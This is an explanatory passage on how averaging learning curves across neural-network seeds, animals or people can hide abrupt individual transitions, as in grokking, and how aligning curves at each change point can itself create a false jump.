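Averages over seeds can be especially misleading for grokking. Opus and Lu trained 16 networks on 40% of the addition table, and these grokked at such different times that their average accuracy would climb over roughly 22,000 epochs even if each network had jumped instantly. Cullen and colleagues averaged their curves of the local learning coefficient over 100 random starts, so those smooth curves could hide sharp changes in the same way.

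### Individual learning curves in animals

Psychologists faced this problem long before transformers existed. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that only individual animals can give valid information about behaviour. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's later warning that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same average.

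In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined the learning curves of individual animals and found abrupt changes. These changes happened at different times in different animals, so the group's average curve was smooth.

Harris, at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted a curve to each rat's responses as it learned to approach a food dispenser, but he got a different result. Individual rats often began to respond only after a delay, and their response rate then rose relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly and the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold fitted the data equally well. Individual curves therefore don't always show a jump, and a delayed response can still come from steady learning.

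Human learning curves give mixed evidence too. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. A series of power laws fitted the individual curves better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance usually dipped briefly at the transitions between power laws, then rose above its earlier level. This suggests that people changed strategy, but they also improved smoothly between the changes.

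For both animals and networks, researchers can line up the individual curves at the moment each one changes before averaging them. But this can also create a false jump. If accuracy only fluctuates and a researcher lines up the curves at each one's first unusually high reading, the average will have a spike there. Using half of the test examples to choose the moment and the other half to draw the curve would remove the part of the spike that comes from sampling noise.
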